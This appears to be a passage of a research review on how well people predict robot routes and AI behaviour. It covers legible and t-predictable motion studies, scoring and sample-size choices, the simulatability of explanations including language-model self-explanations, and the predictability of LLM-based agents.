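Participants may use clues that the designer didn't intend. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had a robot fetch coloured cups and timed how soon people knew which cup it was reaching for. One participant noticed that the robot fetched the cups in the same order every round, and identified the cup very quickly even when the arm's movement was misleading.

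Hidden causes can also distort the results. In *I See What You Did There*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of a robot responding to events. When viewers couldn't see what the robot was responding to, they rated it less predictable and less competent. If the camera angle hides a shut door, participants could therefore mistake a sensible detour for a fault in the planner.

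### Scoring the answers

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that give the whole remaining order correctly, and t-predictability is the model's estimate of that share. Accuracy depends heavily on how many stops are left. With three left, there are six possible orders, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. With four left, there are 24 possible orders, and a random guess is right about 4% of the time. An accuracy of 30% with four stops left is therefore further above chance than 40% with three.

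Predicting better than chance doesn't show that a person learned anything from the robot's opening move, because someone who always guesses the nearest office next will often be right. The test therefore needs an efficient planner for comparison.

Edit distance gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the guess into the true order. If the robot visits B, C, D and E, the guess B, C, E, D has a distance of 2, and the fully reversed order has a distance of 4. With only three stops left, every wrong order is exactly two edits from the right one, so edit distance gives no more information than exact match. It also doesn't distinguish early mistakes from late ones. The guess C, B, D, E also has a distance of 2, but someone relying on it would go to the wrong door first.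 If people only need to know the next stop, the designer should score that stop alone.

Time to commit is how long people watch a robot before acting on their prediction of what it will do. This measure is useful when researchers can't stop the robot. Liu and colleagues paused their simulation to question participants, but they did not pause their real robot arm because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and might have been unsafe. Researchers who measure time to commit also need to count wrong commitments, since participants can commit quickly by guessing.

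Preference is the easiest thing to measure, because the designer only has to ask people which robot they would rather work with. Preference matters if people are free to refuse the robot, but they may like it for reasons unrelated to how well they can predict its actions.

### Predicting the rest of a route online

Fisac and colleagues tested their t-predictable planners in an online experiment. They recruited 242 people and excluded 42 who failed attention checks, leaving 200 for analysis.

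Participants first practised by guiding a cartoon person round 15 layouts of five or six targets, choosing what they thought was the quickest route. They then watched three robots of different colours in the same layouts. One took the shortest route (0-predictable), and the other two used the 1-predictable and 2-predictable planners. Each participant saw zero, one or two of the robot's opening moves, the same number every time. They then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them, and watched it finish.

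People guessed most accurately when the planner's t matched the number of moves they had seen. The table shows which robot did best on accuracy, measured by edit distance, and on two measures of preference. Fisac and colleagues asked participants to choose a favourite robot after every ninth trial and to rank the robots at the end.

| Moves seen | Best guesses | Favourite during the experiment | Final ranking |
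|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shortest route | Shortest route | Shortest route |
| 1 | 1-predictable | 1-predictable | 1-predictable, but not significantly ahead of the shortest route |
| 2 | 2-predictable, but not significantly ahead of 1-predictable | No significant difference between 1- and 2-predictable | No significant difference between 1- and 2-predictable |

After two moves, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the 2-predictable and 1-predictable robots (p = 0.56). Both were significantly easier to predict than the robot that took the shortest route. For that robot, seeing a second move did not significantly improve people's guesses, so watching an efficient robot for longer may not help much.

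For each combination of layout, planner and number of moves shown, Fisac and colleagues also compared the model's predicted probability of a correct guess with the share of participants who guessed correctly. The correlation was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). The researchers had set beta to 1 before the experiment instead of fitting it to the participants' answers, which makes the match more convincing.

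Some of that correlation would probably appear with any reasonable model, because both people and models do better when fewer targets are left. A correlation also doesn't show that the model's probabilities are right. It would be perfect even if people were correct exactly half as often as the model predicted in every layout. A designer deciding how many minutes of detour to accept for a better guess also needs the actual success rates.

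The choice of layouts favoured the new planners. Fisac and colleagues kept only the 176 random layouts in which the three planners chose different routes. They removed some in which the robot passed close to a target without stopping, then picked the 15 with the largest predicted gains. This is a sensible way to test whether the idea works at all, but the average benefit in an ordinary building would be smaller, because at least two of the planners chose the same route in the other 94 random layouts.

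### Odd openings and frustrated observers

The 2-predictable robot often began with two moves that looked irrational, and people's comments on it were mixed even when they had seen both moves. Some found it easy to predict, while others called it misleading or complained of its "weird starting points". People who had seen fewer than two moves were harsher. One wrote that the robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose".

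An efficient robot can also frustrate people. Participants who had seen none of the shortest-route robot's moves tended to call it logical. Those who had to predict its next moves after seeing the first one or two were more likely to call it ineffective, and one compared it to "a dysfunctional computer". One person suspected the robot was taking the best route but was still frustrated at having no idea what it would do.

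The 1-predictable robot had the best reviews overall, though many people who had seen no moves found it random or confusing. The 1-predictable planner looks like the better choice when a designer doesn't know whether observers will see one move or two, because it was not significantly harder to guess after two moves than the 2-predictable planner, and its openings annoyed fewer people.

### Acting on the prediction

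Clicking on targets has no consequences, so Fisac and colleagues ran a second study in which people had to act on their predictions. Fourteen participants from the Berkeley community worked with a wheeled robot that visited five targets projected on the floor. Each participant used a smartphone to steer a small ball-shaped robot, which had to jam an imaginary security sensor at the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot arrived. If the larger robot reached an active sensor, the trial failed.

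Each person did four trials with the shortest-route planner and four with the 1-predictable planner. Timing made the task harder, because participants who waited to see more of the route had less time to steer. Fisac and colleagues took the four layouts from the online experiment, but this time balanced them so that online participants had guessed better with the 1-predictable planner in some, better with the shortest-route planner in others, and about equally well in the rest.

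Participants completed significantly more trials with the 1-predictable robot and jammed the sensors in the right order significantly more often. Twelve of the 14 preferred it, and their ratings of the collaboration were 0.87 points higher on average. The paper reports significance tests for the two performance measures but no success rates, so readers can't tell how large the improvements were.

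The preference result is also imprecise because the study had 14 participants. A 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would prefer the 1-predictable robot runs from about 57% to 98%. The study is good evidence that predictable plans can help people act, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much they help.

### Making tea with a robot arm

Dragan and colleagues studied a task in which people didn't know the goal. In a mock coffee shop, a two-armed robot reached for one of four coloured cups while the participant gathered tea ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Eighteen people worked through four orders with each of three kinds of motion:

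- **Functional** motion reached the cup without hitting anything, but could twist and turn on the way.
- **Predictable** motion went efficiently to the cup.
- **Legible** motion swung to one side to make the choice of cup clear early.

In the third order, the important one, the two remaining cups stood close together at the back. Dragan and colleagues timed how long each participant took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. Participants took 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and significantly longer with functional motion than with either. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster with legible than with predictable motion. In the first order, where the cups were far apart, times for legible and predictable motion did not differ.

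Recognising the cup sooner did not reliably help participants finish sooner. Fifteen people completed the third order faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average time saved was not statistically significant. In videos, some participants started early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Measuring only how quickly people recognised the cup would have missed this hesitation.

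The planner that produces the functional motion samples paths at random, so it can produce many different ones for the same cup. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set and used the least legible, because they wanted to show the effect of a path that happens to mislead people. The functional motion's poor results therefore reflect a misleading path rather than a typical one from that planner. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between legible and predictable motion.

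People rated functional motion significantly lower on every questionnaire scale, including trust, safety and fluency. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but not significantly. For example, participants' average agreement that the robot's target was easy to predict was 6.61 out of 7 for legible motion and 6.00 for predictable motion. The difference was clearer when participants had to choose between the three types of motion, with 12 of the 18 preferring legible motion.

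### Why the easiest motion seemed the most expected

Participants also rated how well each motion matched what they would have expected if they had known which cup was the target. They tended to rate the legible motion slightly higher than the predictable one, even though the predictable motion's planner is designed to match people's expectations and the practice round had used predictable motion. Their ratings for expectedness and clarity of intent had a correlation of 0.91, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

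Participants had to work out which cup the robot would choose, and when a motion made that easy, they concluded that it was the natural way to move. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. Some participants described the exaggerated reach as direct or efficient, and some wrongly thought the efficient reach had started towards the other cup.

To check this explanation, the researchers ran an online follow-up with 16 people who didn't have to work out the goal. The participants first imagined how the robot would move, then watched both motions and chose the one closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time, significantly more than half (p = 0.025). Each person probably answered twice, since 22 out of 32 answers would give this p-value, while 11 out of 16 would not be significant.

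The follow-up is small, but it addresses a problem with any questionnaire that people fill in after working with a robot. By then they know what the robot did and whether it helped them. To learn what they expected, the experimenter has to ask before they see the robot act.

### Getting used to a robot

A designer could let people learn a robot's habits instead of changing how it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how well this works with the reaching movements of the robot HERB. Twenty-five people looked at pictures of HERB about to reach for a bottle and described how they thought its arm would move. They then watched videos of three possible movements and picked the one they had expected, or none. Next, they watched HERB reach for bottles in 13 positions and took the same test again, without ever learning the right answers.

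Participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It was 84% for reaches shown in the examples but did not improve for bottle positions they hadn't seen, which suggests that they were partly remembering particular movements. However, the differences between kinds of reach were not statistically significant.

A second group of 24 watched HERB move less naturally, with more movement in the shoulder and less in the wrist. Their accuracy rose from 34%, about what guessing would give, to only 48%. In tests where the natural movement was an option, people still chose it 48% of the time after training, and chose the movement they had just been watching 43% of the time.

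Seeing more examples did not make people's predictions more accurate. Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the unnatural version with groups of 25 people who saw 13, 21 or 29 examples. Accuracy was no higher with 21 examples than with 13, and it was lower with 29. They suspect that people who saw many examples stopped remembering individual cases and formed a general but less accurate idea of the movement, though the drop may also have been due to chance.

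These results all concern the path of an arm with seven joints, which is hard to learn. In the maze experiment by Lepers and colleagues, people quickly learned a robot's habit of turning one way. A delivery robot that always goes clockwise is probably more like the maze robot than the arm, so a designer shouldn't rule out familiarity as a way to make its route predictable.

Practice can also make people too confident. In a further experiment, 16 people stood beside HERB, as close as they thought safe. After watching examples of its movements, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and half of them were then too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance. Although the increase in the number standing too close fell just short of statistical significance, it is a good reason to test how people act on their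 predictions as well as whether they make them.

### Feeling able to predict

People's confidence that they can predict a system can be almost unrelated to how well they predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire to measure this confidence, with statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner". They had 200 people study 20 examples of a program labelling restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predict its labels for new sentences, and fill in the questionnaire. They then compared participants' questionnaire scores with how well they had predicted the labels.

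The correlation between feeling able to predict and predicting correctly was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. When Schuff and colleagues made the program's behaviour more random, people's predictions became less accurate but their confidence didn't fall. In an analysis that accounted for several other factors, people who felt more able to predict were moderately more accurate, but those who trusted the program more were less accurate.

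This program classified text and had no plan to carry out. Participants could also judge for themselves whether a review was positive, which Schuff and colleagues suspect gave them a false sense of understanding the program. Something similar could easily happen with a robot, though, since most people have their own ideas about the best route through a building.

Ratings can miss real differences too. In the first study in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people walked back and forth along a narrow hallway, repeatedly meeting an oncoming robot that used five different control methods. They rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where it was going, and the ratings did not differ significantly between methods. But everyone knew that the robot was going to the far end of the hallway, so the question probably didn't measure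 what they needed to predict, which was the side it would pass on.

The researchers then measured how long before the closest approach each encounter was resolved, meaning that both parties were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. Encounters were resolved 1.63 seconds before the closest approach when the robot exaggerated which side it would pass on, 0.28 seconds before with ordinary collision avoidance, and 0.08 seconds before when the robot made only its destination clear. In a second group of 45, who answered questions about a recording as they walked, ratings again did not differ significantly between the three methods tested. Exaggerating the passing side still resolved encounters earlier than ordinary collision avoidance, at 2.35 seconds before the closest approach compared with 0.81.

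This measure doesn't isolate prediction either. An encounter also resolves earlier if the robot gets out of the way, and the robot did a larger share of the avoiding with the more successful methods. An experimenter could separate prediction from the robot's avoidance by stopping some encounters early and asking people which side the robot will take. The researchers chose the measure after the ratings showed no difference, so a new study would need to confirm the result.

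People can also find a robot clearer without liking it more. In the shared-control simulation by Liu and colleagues, people found the most legible assistance more intuitive but no better to work with. On the real arm, where the researchers compared only standard and legible assistance, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so people may have been giving their overall impression twice. Asking only one of these questions would have changed the conclusion from the simulation, but not from the arm.

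### How many people

The number of participants needed depends on how much the more predictable planner improves people's guesses. In the three-room example, the modelled chance of correctly guessing the rest of the route was 55% for the shortest route and 90% for the more predictable one. If those figures are right and each person answers once, about 25 people per planner are enough for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the more predictable route raises accuracy only to 65%, about 375 people per planner are needed.

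A small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole, and corrected it by hand when they saw fit. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgement of when the robot needed correcting. But each of the six conditions had only ten people, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be too few to detect a benefit.

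Collecting more answers from each person reduces uncertainty less than it seems to. That study produced more than 1,950 corrections, and the analysis of their timing treated each one as independent. One person's corrections tend to resemble each other, so the analysis understates the uncertainty. Fisac and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their analysis of preferences by allowing for differences between participants, but their main accuracy analysis allowed only for differences between layouts.

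The corrections also show why an experimenter should ask for a prediction instead of inferring it from behaviour. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections when the robot was usually wrong, but only 3% when it was usually right. The researchers suggest that people gave the less accurate robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. Someone who missed a correction could have suspected a mistake but waited too long.

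### Which layouts

A layout that is too easy can hide a real difference between planners. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), participants watched a robot reach for an object and, after each section of the movement, ranked the five objects it was most likely to be reaching for. In an uncluttered layout, two planners designed for legibility did similarly well, and people seemed fairly sure of the target with either one. The ranking adds to a single guess by showing whether the right object was a close second or not considered at all.

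A deliberately hard layout can exaggerate a method's benefit. Liu and colleagues note that their results with two neighbouring targets may not extend to cluttered scenes or many possible goals. The best solution for a designer is to test two sets of layouts. The first should contain layouts where the planners' routes differ most, to see whether the method can work. The second should be a random sample from the real building, to see how often the method helps. This sample should include places where both planners choose the same route, since they count towards the average benefit.

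None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here repeats the online test of t-predictability, and participants in the maze experiment by Lepers and colleagues predicted only one move at a time. A direct replication could use Fisac and colleagues' three planners on randomly chosen layouts and report the exact success rate for each planner. It could also test whether people still guess well when the robot's first move has delayed them.

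## Judging an explanation by whether it improves prediction

An experiment in which people predict a robot's route can also measure how useful an explanation is, by comparing the accuracy of people who have the explanation with that of people who don't. This tests simulatability, which is how well a person, or a stand-in for one, can predict what a system will do. It doesn't measure how clear or convincing the explanation sounds. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, describes a hypothetical model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a silly rule, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone who reads it can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

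The size of the gain depends on how much room there was for improvement. People who already predict correctly 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

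An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 because it removes half the mistakes. One that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% also scores 0.5. A negative score means that the explanation misled people. The score becomes unstable when there are few mistakes to remove. If people are right 95% of the time without help, a change of one percentage point in their accuracy with the explanation changes the score by 0.2.

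### The same case or a changed one

In forward simulation, people predict what the system will do in the case being explained. For example, a visitor hears why the parcel robot is going the long way round to A and then predicts its next turn. In counterfactual simulation, people see what the system did in one case, with an explanation, and predict what it would do in a changed case. For example, the experimenter might ask the visitor which way the robot would go if builders levelled the ramp.

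Forward simulation, in which people predict a program's next action, is easy to set up, but it favours explanations that contain the answer. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people look at scenes from Ms. Pac-Man beside a decision tree (a chart of if-then rules) and work out which action the tree selects. This tests whether people can follow the chart, which they could do without learning anything about how the program plays. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fair test of next-action prediction has to exclude explanations that mention the next action, even though some users need that information. They add that a single action reveals little about a plan with hundreds of steps. People could predict the next subgoal instead, but researchers have no agreed way to identify a program's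 subgoals and may have to label them by hand.

In a test from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a team of search-and-rescue agents had failed at a task, along with an explanation of what had gone wrong. They then had to predict the agents' behaviour on a different map.

The case people are asked to predict shouldn't be too different from the one explained. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research, in which a language model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, people also need to know what it has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't cover.

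### Predicting what a game-playing program will do

Much of the evidence on sequences of actions comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained a program to play a simplified version of the war game StarCraft II and divided 120 people into four equal groups. Each person watched five clips of the program playing. Three groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Two of these groups got answers from a causal graph, a diagram of how each action affects the things the program needs to win. One such answer was that the program built supply depots instead of barracks because more depots would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings.

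Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action. In the table, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Short causal explanation | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanation | 63% |
| Which quantity the action was likely to increase | 56% |
| None | 53% |

People made about a third fewer mistakes with the short causal explanation than with no explanation, a significant improvement. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. In four of the eight clips, the program's behaviour followed a causal chain that participants had already seen. In the other four, they had to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse. None of the explanations significantly affected trust, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

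Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found that explanations improved prediction less consistently. Their 124 participants, none of them computer science students, tried to predict which of four objects a program would attack. One group saw maps showing which parts of the scene most affected the program's choice. Another saw bars showing the reward the program expected from each option. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants saw the explanation only after each prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned to a new scene.

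The group that saw both displays described the program's strategy significantly better than the group that saw neither. But across 14 predictions, no group improved with practice, and no display was consistently the most helpful. When the program made a surprising choice, no group did better than random guessing. In three of the scenes, accuracy was lowest among people with both displays and highest among those with neither. Some participants with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen, and they ran out of time more often than the other three groups put together.

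Someone who can describe a strategy may still be unable to predict the next move, and more information can make prediction worse. In an experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps of what had influenced a Pac-Man program helped people predict its moves no more than plain screenshots did.

Later researchers have used language models to write the explanations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to a program's behaviour in a search-and-rescue game. They then had a language model turn the rules that led to the current action into prose. Twenty-nine people predicted the program's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations based on the tree multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4, which would raise a 50% chance to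 80%. They helped about as much as explanations by a human expert.

The researchers also had the language model write explanations from examples of the program's behaviour, without the tree. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with these. Together, the two ratios imply that people predicted worse after reading the explanations without the tree than before. Yet participants had no significant preference between the two kinds. Some said that an explanation that didn't fit this program could still be valid for another one. People always made their first guess without an explanation, so considering the question a second time may account for part of the improvement over no explanation, but it can't account for the difference between the two kinds.

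In the same experiments, GPT-4 predicted the next action of a program using the "rescue" strategy from its own tree-based explanations. It was right 80% of the time when the program was still on its way to a target, but only 40% of the time when the current action completed the errand, because the rules behind that action rarely covered what came next. Likewise, an explanation of why the parcel robot is going to A may not help people guess where it will go after A.

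The most recent result comes from a very small study, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026). Eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen a few steps later in a simple war game. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with a causal graph and four out of eight without one. The conditions also differed in that only people without the graph could look back at earlier moments in the game. The researchers present the result as exploratory.

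### Language models that explain their own answers

Most 2026 research on simulatability concerns language models that answer a question and then explain the answer. These experiments test predictions of single answers, not sequences of actions, so they provide only indirect evidence about plans.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

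People's comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, but not when the new answer depended on a condition it didn't mention. Sometimes an explanation led people to change a correct guess to a wrong one. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

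Language models given the same prediction task seemed to benefit far more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may have come from answering more often, because the models could abstain for lack of information. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than a coin toss. The model and the human participants made the same prediction in only about 60% of cases.

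Mayne and colleagues tested explanations by 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differed in one or two details. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the explaining models' answers. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. But 6% to 15% of the explanations from the models examined in detail led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

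*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several types of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. No people took part. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
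|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The influential text, rewritten more fluently | 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

Fluent writing didn't make up for missing information. But the ranking of explanations also depends on the test. In the January study, step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over justifications written afterwards.

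Some of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from information about the passage rather than about the model. One published example of reasoning includes the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Anyone who had read the reasoning could tell that this question had no answer, whichever model they were predicting. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 for predicting that model's own answers.

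### When a language model takes the person's place

*ConSim* (2025) describes an automated procedure for testing explanations of programs that sort text into categories. A language model reads a description of the task, studies examples of the program's decisions, and then predicts how the program will sort new texts. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) repeated this procedure in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found that a language model can score well without using the explanation.

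The program had sorted half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a stand-in that always gave the true category would score 0.5. But stand-ins that saw only the category names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several sets of texts. To reach 0.7, a stand-in must match at least 40% of the program's mistakes, even if it matches every correct decision. Perhaps the same ambiguous texts mislead both the program and the stand-ins.

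Adding explanations changed the predictions very little. In one test, the stand-in had to predict whether a program would classify a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs that the person was a dentist, and another listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as signs that the person was not. The stand-in's average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Telling the stand-in explicitly to imitate the program generally lowered its score.

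*ConSim* replaces the category names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the stand-in can't simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score highly just by revealing which category each label stands for, for example that "Class_0" means "surgeon". The one they tested contained no information about how the program makes decisions, but it scored higher than every real explanation method in the study.

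They recommend these controls:

- Include a large share of cases in which the program makes mistakes.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the answer, and distrust any ranking that it wins.
- Use several language models as stand-ins and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.
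- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The stand-ins in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models may make better use of explanations. But larger models are also better at solving the task themselves, and a stand-in that can work out the parcel robot's shortest route from a floor plan will predict most of its trips whatever the explanation contains.

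### A test for explanations of plans

To test whether the explanation "My wheels can't climb ramps" helps people predict what the parcel robot will do, a designer should ask them about trips that the explanation doesn't describe. Suppose participants first see the robot take the long way to A. Some hear only its route ("I'm going to A by way of C and B"), while others hear about its wheels. The table shows what each group would probably predict for later trips to A.

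| What participants learn before the later trip | Route the robot takes | People who heard the route | People who heard the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Long | Right | Right |
| Someone has painted the ramp | Long | Right | Right |
| Builders have levelled the ramp, and the robot's map is up to date | Direct | Wrong | Right |
| Builders have levelled the ramp, but the robot's map is out of date | Long | Right | Wrong |

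Both groups get three out of four right, so the designer should report each kind of trip separately, because an overall average would hide the difference between the groups. The painted ramp is included to identify people who predict a different route whenever anything changes. For the last two trips, participants shouldn't be told whether anyone has updated the map, because they need to predict the robot's mistake from what an ordinary observer would know.

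Trips on which the planner errs or surprises people should make up a large share of the test. If the robot takes the obvious route on 90% of its trips, someone who always guesses the obvious route will be right 90% of the time without understanding the planner. If half the test trips are surprising, the same person will score only 50%. To estimate an explanation's benefit in daily use, the designer can weight the results for each kind of trip by how often it happens.

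The test also needs a group that gets no explanation and a group that gets facts about the building but not about the robot, such as "There is a ramp between the mail room and A". If the group given only building facts predicts as well as the people who heard about the wheels, the benefit came from learning about the ramp. No one should be in more than one group, since anyone who guesses twice may do better the second time just from having thought longer.

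Participants should give a probability with every guess, because an explanation can make people surer without making them more accurate. One way to score these probabilities is to subtract each one from the outcome (1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one), square the difference, and average the results, so that lower scores are better. Suppose people are 60% sure of their guesses and right 60% of the time, which gives a score of 0.24. If an explanation makes them 90% sure but right only 62% of the time, the score worsens to 0.31. People who take precautions only when unsure would be worse off with this explanation, because they would skip precautions even though 38% of their guesses are wrong.

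Language models could help choose which explanations to test on people. A designer should first check that the models' scores fall when the explanation is missing or false, and that their predictions resemble people's on a sample of trips.

### Useful explanations and true ones

A false explanation of a system's behavior can still improve prediction. Suppose the parcel robot can climb the ramp but avoids it because the office manager has marked it as reserved for wheelchairs. People who wrongly believe that the robot's wheels can't climb the ramp will still correctly predict that it takes the long route to A, and that it takes the direct route once the ramp is gone. They will predict wrongly only when the manager lifts the restriction. Researchers who don't test that case can't tell the false explanation from the true one.

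Zhang, Guo and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose, just as people plan around their pets using rough ideas of what the animals are thinking. False details in their explanations did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, but participants couldn't reliably spot them, so someone who later relied on one of those details for another purpose might not have known it was false.

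Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the system really decides, should help an observer predict what it does in similar cases. Their best evidence is that a model's own explanations led to better predictions of its behavior than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. If only general knowledge of the task mattered, the stronger models' explanations should have worked at least as well. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that particular model, although the June result for step-by-step reasoning shows that much of a predictive gain can come from the task.

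A true explanation can also fail to help people predict. The displays that Anderson and colleagues used were exact and unsimplified, yet people who saw both made the worst predictions in some scenes. A record of every route the parcel robot's planner considered would be accurate too, but few people could use it to guess the next turn. An explanation that fails a prediction test may therefore still be true, because the test shows only that the people tested couldn't use it in those cases.

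*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats three qualities of an explanation as separate and needing separate tests: how understandable it seems, how much it helps someone reach a goal, and how faithfully it reflects the system's decisions. Which quality matters most depends on the person. The occupant of office C, who only wants to know when to expect a parcel, can manage with a false explanation that predicts well. An engineer who has to stop the robot from repeating an accident needs the real cause, and should test a suspected cause by changing it in the planner and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes.

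## Anticipating agents built on language models

The parcel robot's planner looks for the shortest route through a building it has a map of. An agent built on a language model starts with a request in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a web search, a calendar or an email program. The language model picks a tool and fills in details such as the recipient and text of an email. The agent's software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next tool, and so on until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

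### Which assumptions no longer hold

The Boltzmann model bases each plan's probability on its cost, but an agent built on a language model typically isn't given a cost to minimize. A designer could count the agent's steps or spending as its cost, and users may expect it not to waste either, but its choices need not minimize that count. Making the lowest-cost completion stand out, as a t-predictable planner does, doesn't help people predict the agent's next steps if it then does something else.

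The model also needs a set of completions to compare. An agent can word an email in endless ways, so a designer must first decide which differences between actions matter.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that many still did worse when a request was phrased differently, although the latest ones had improved modestly. A Boltzmann observer would not predict any effect from rewording, because it considers only the starting state, the goal and the costs.

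Beta describes an observer's uncertainty about a planner, which may behave regularly. With a language model, some of the uncertainty comes from the agent itself, because the program usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to different actions. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, but runs still differed. They attributed this to causes such as rounding errors and server load.

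Plans also change as results arrive. If no venue is free on the chosen date, an agent might try another date or town, or ask the user. A policy can cover uncertain outcomes when the planner has a probability for each, as with the doors on the parcel robot's route, but nobody can list everything a web search might return.

### Foreseeing success and foreseeing actions

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's "predictability" by asking it how confident it is that it succeeded and comparing its answers with its results. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence does well on this measure, even if no user could guess which tools it will use.

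Recent models report more accurate confidence levels, but on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, their scores have not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. Good confidence scores would help a user decide whether to check the result, but not anticipate the agent's actions, because in these tests the agent reports its confidence after it has finished.

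To anticipate actions, a user has three main sources of evidence:

| What the user does | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's plan | The intended steps, before anything has happened | Departures from the plan, and details it leaves out |
| Watches the first actions | Which approach the agent is taking this time | Later changes of approach |
| Compares earlier runs | The agent's habits, and how much its actions vary | Which path it will take this time |

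### Whether people notice a bad plan

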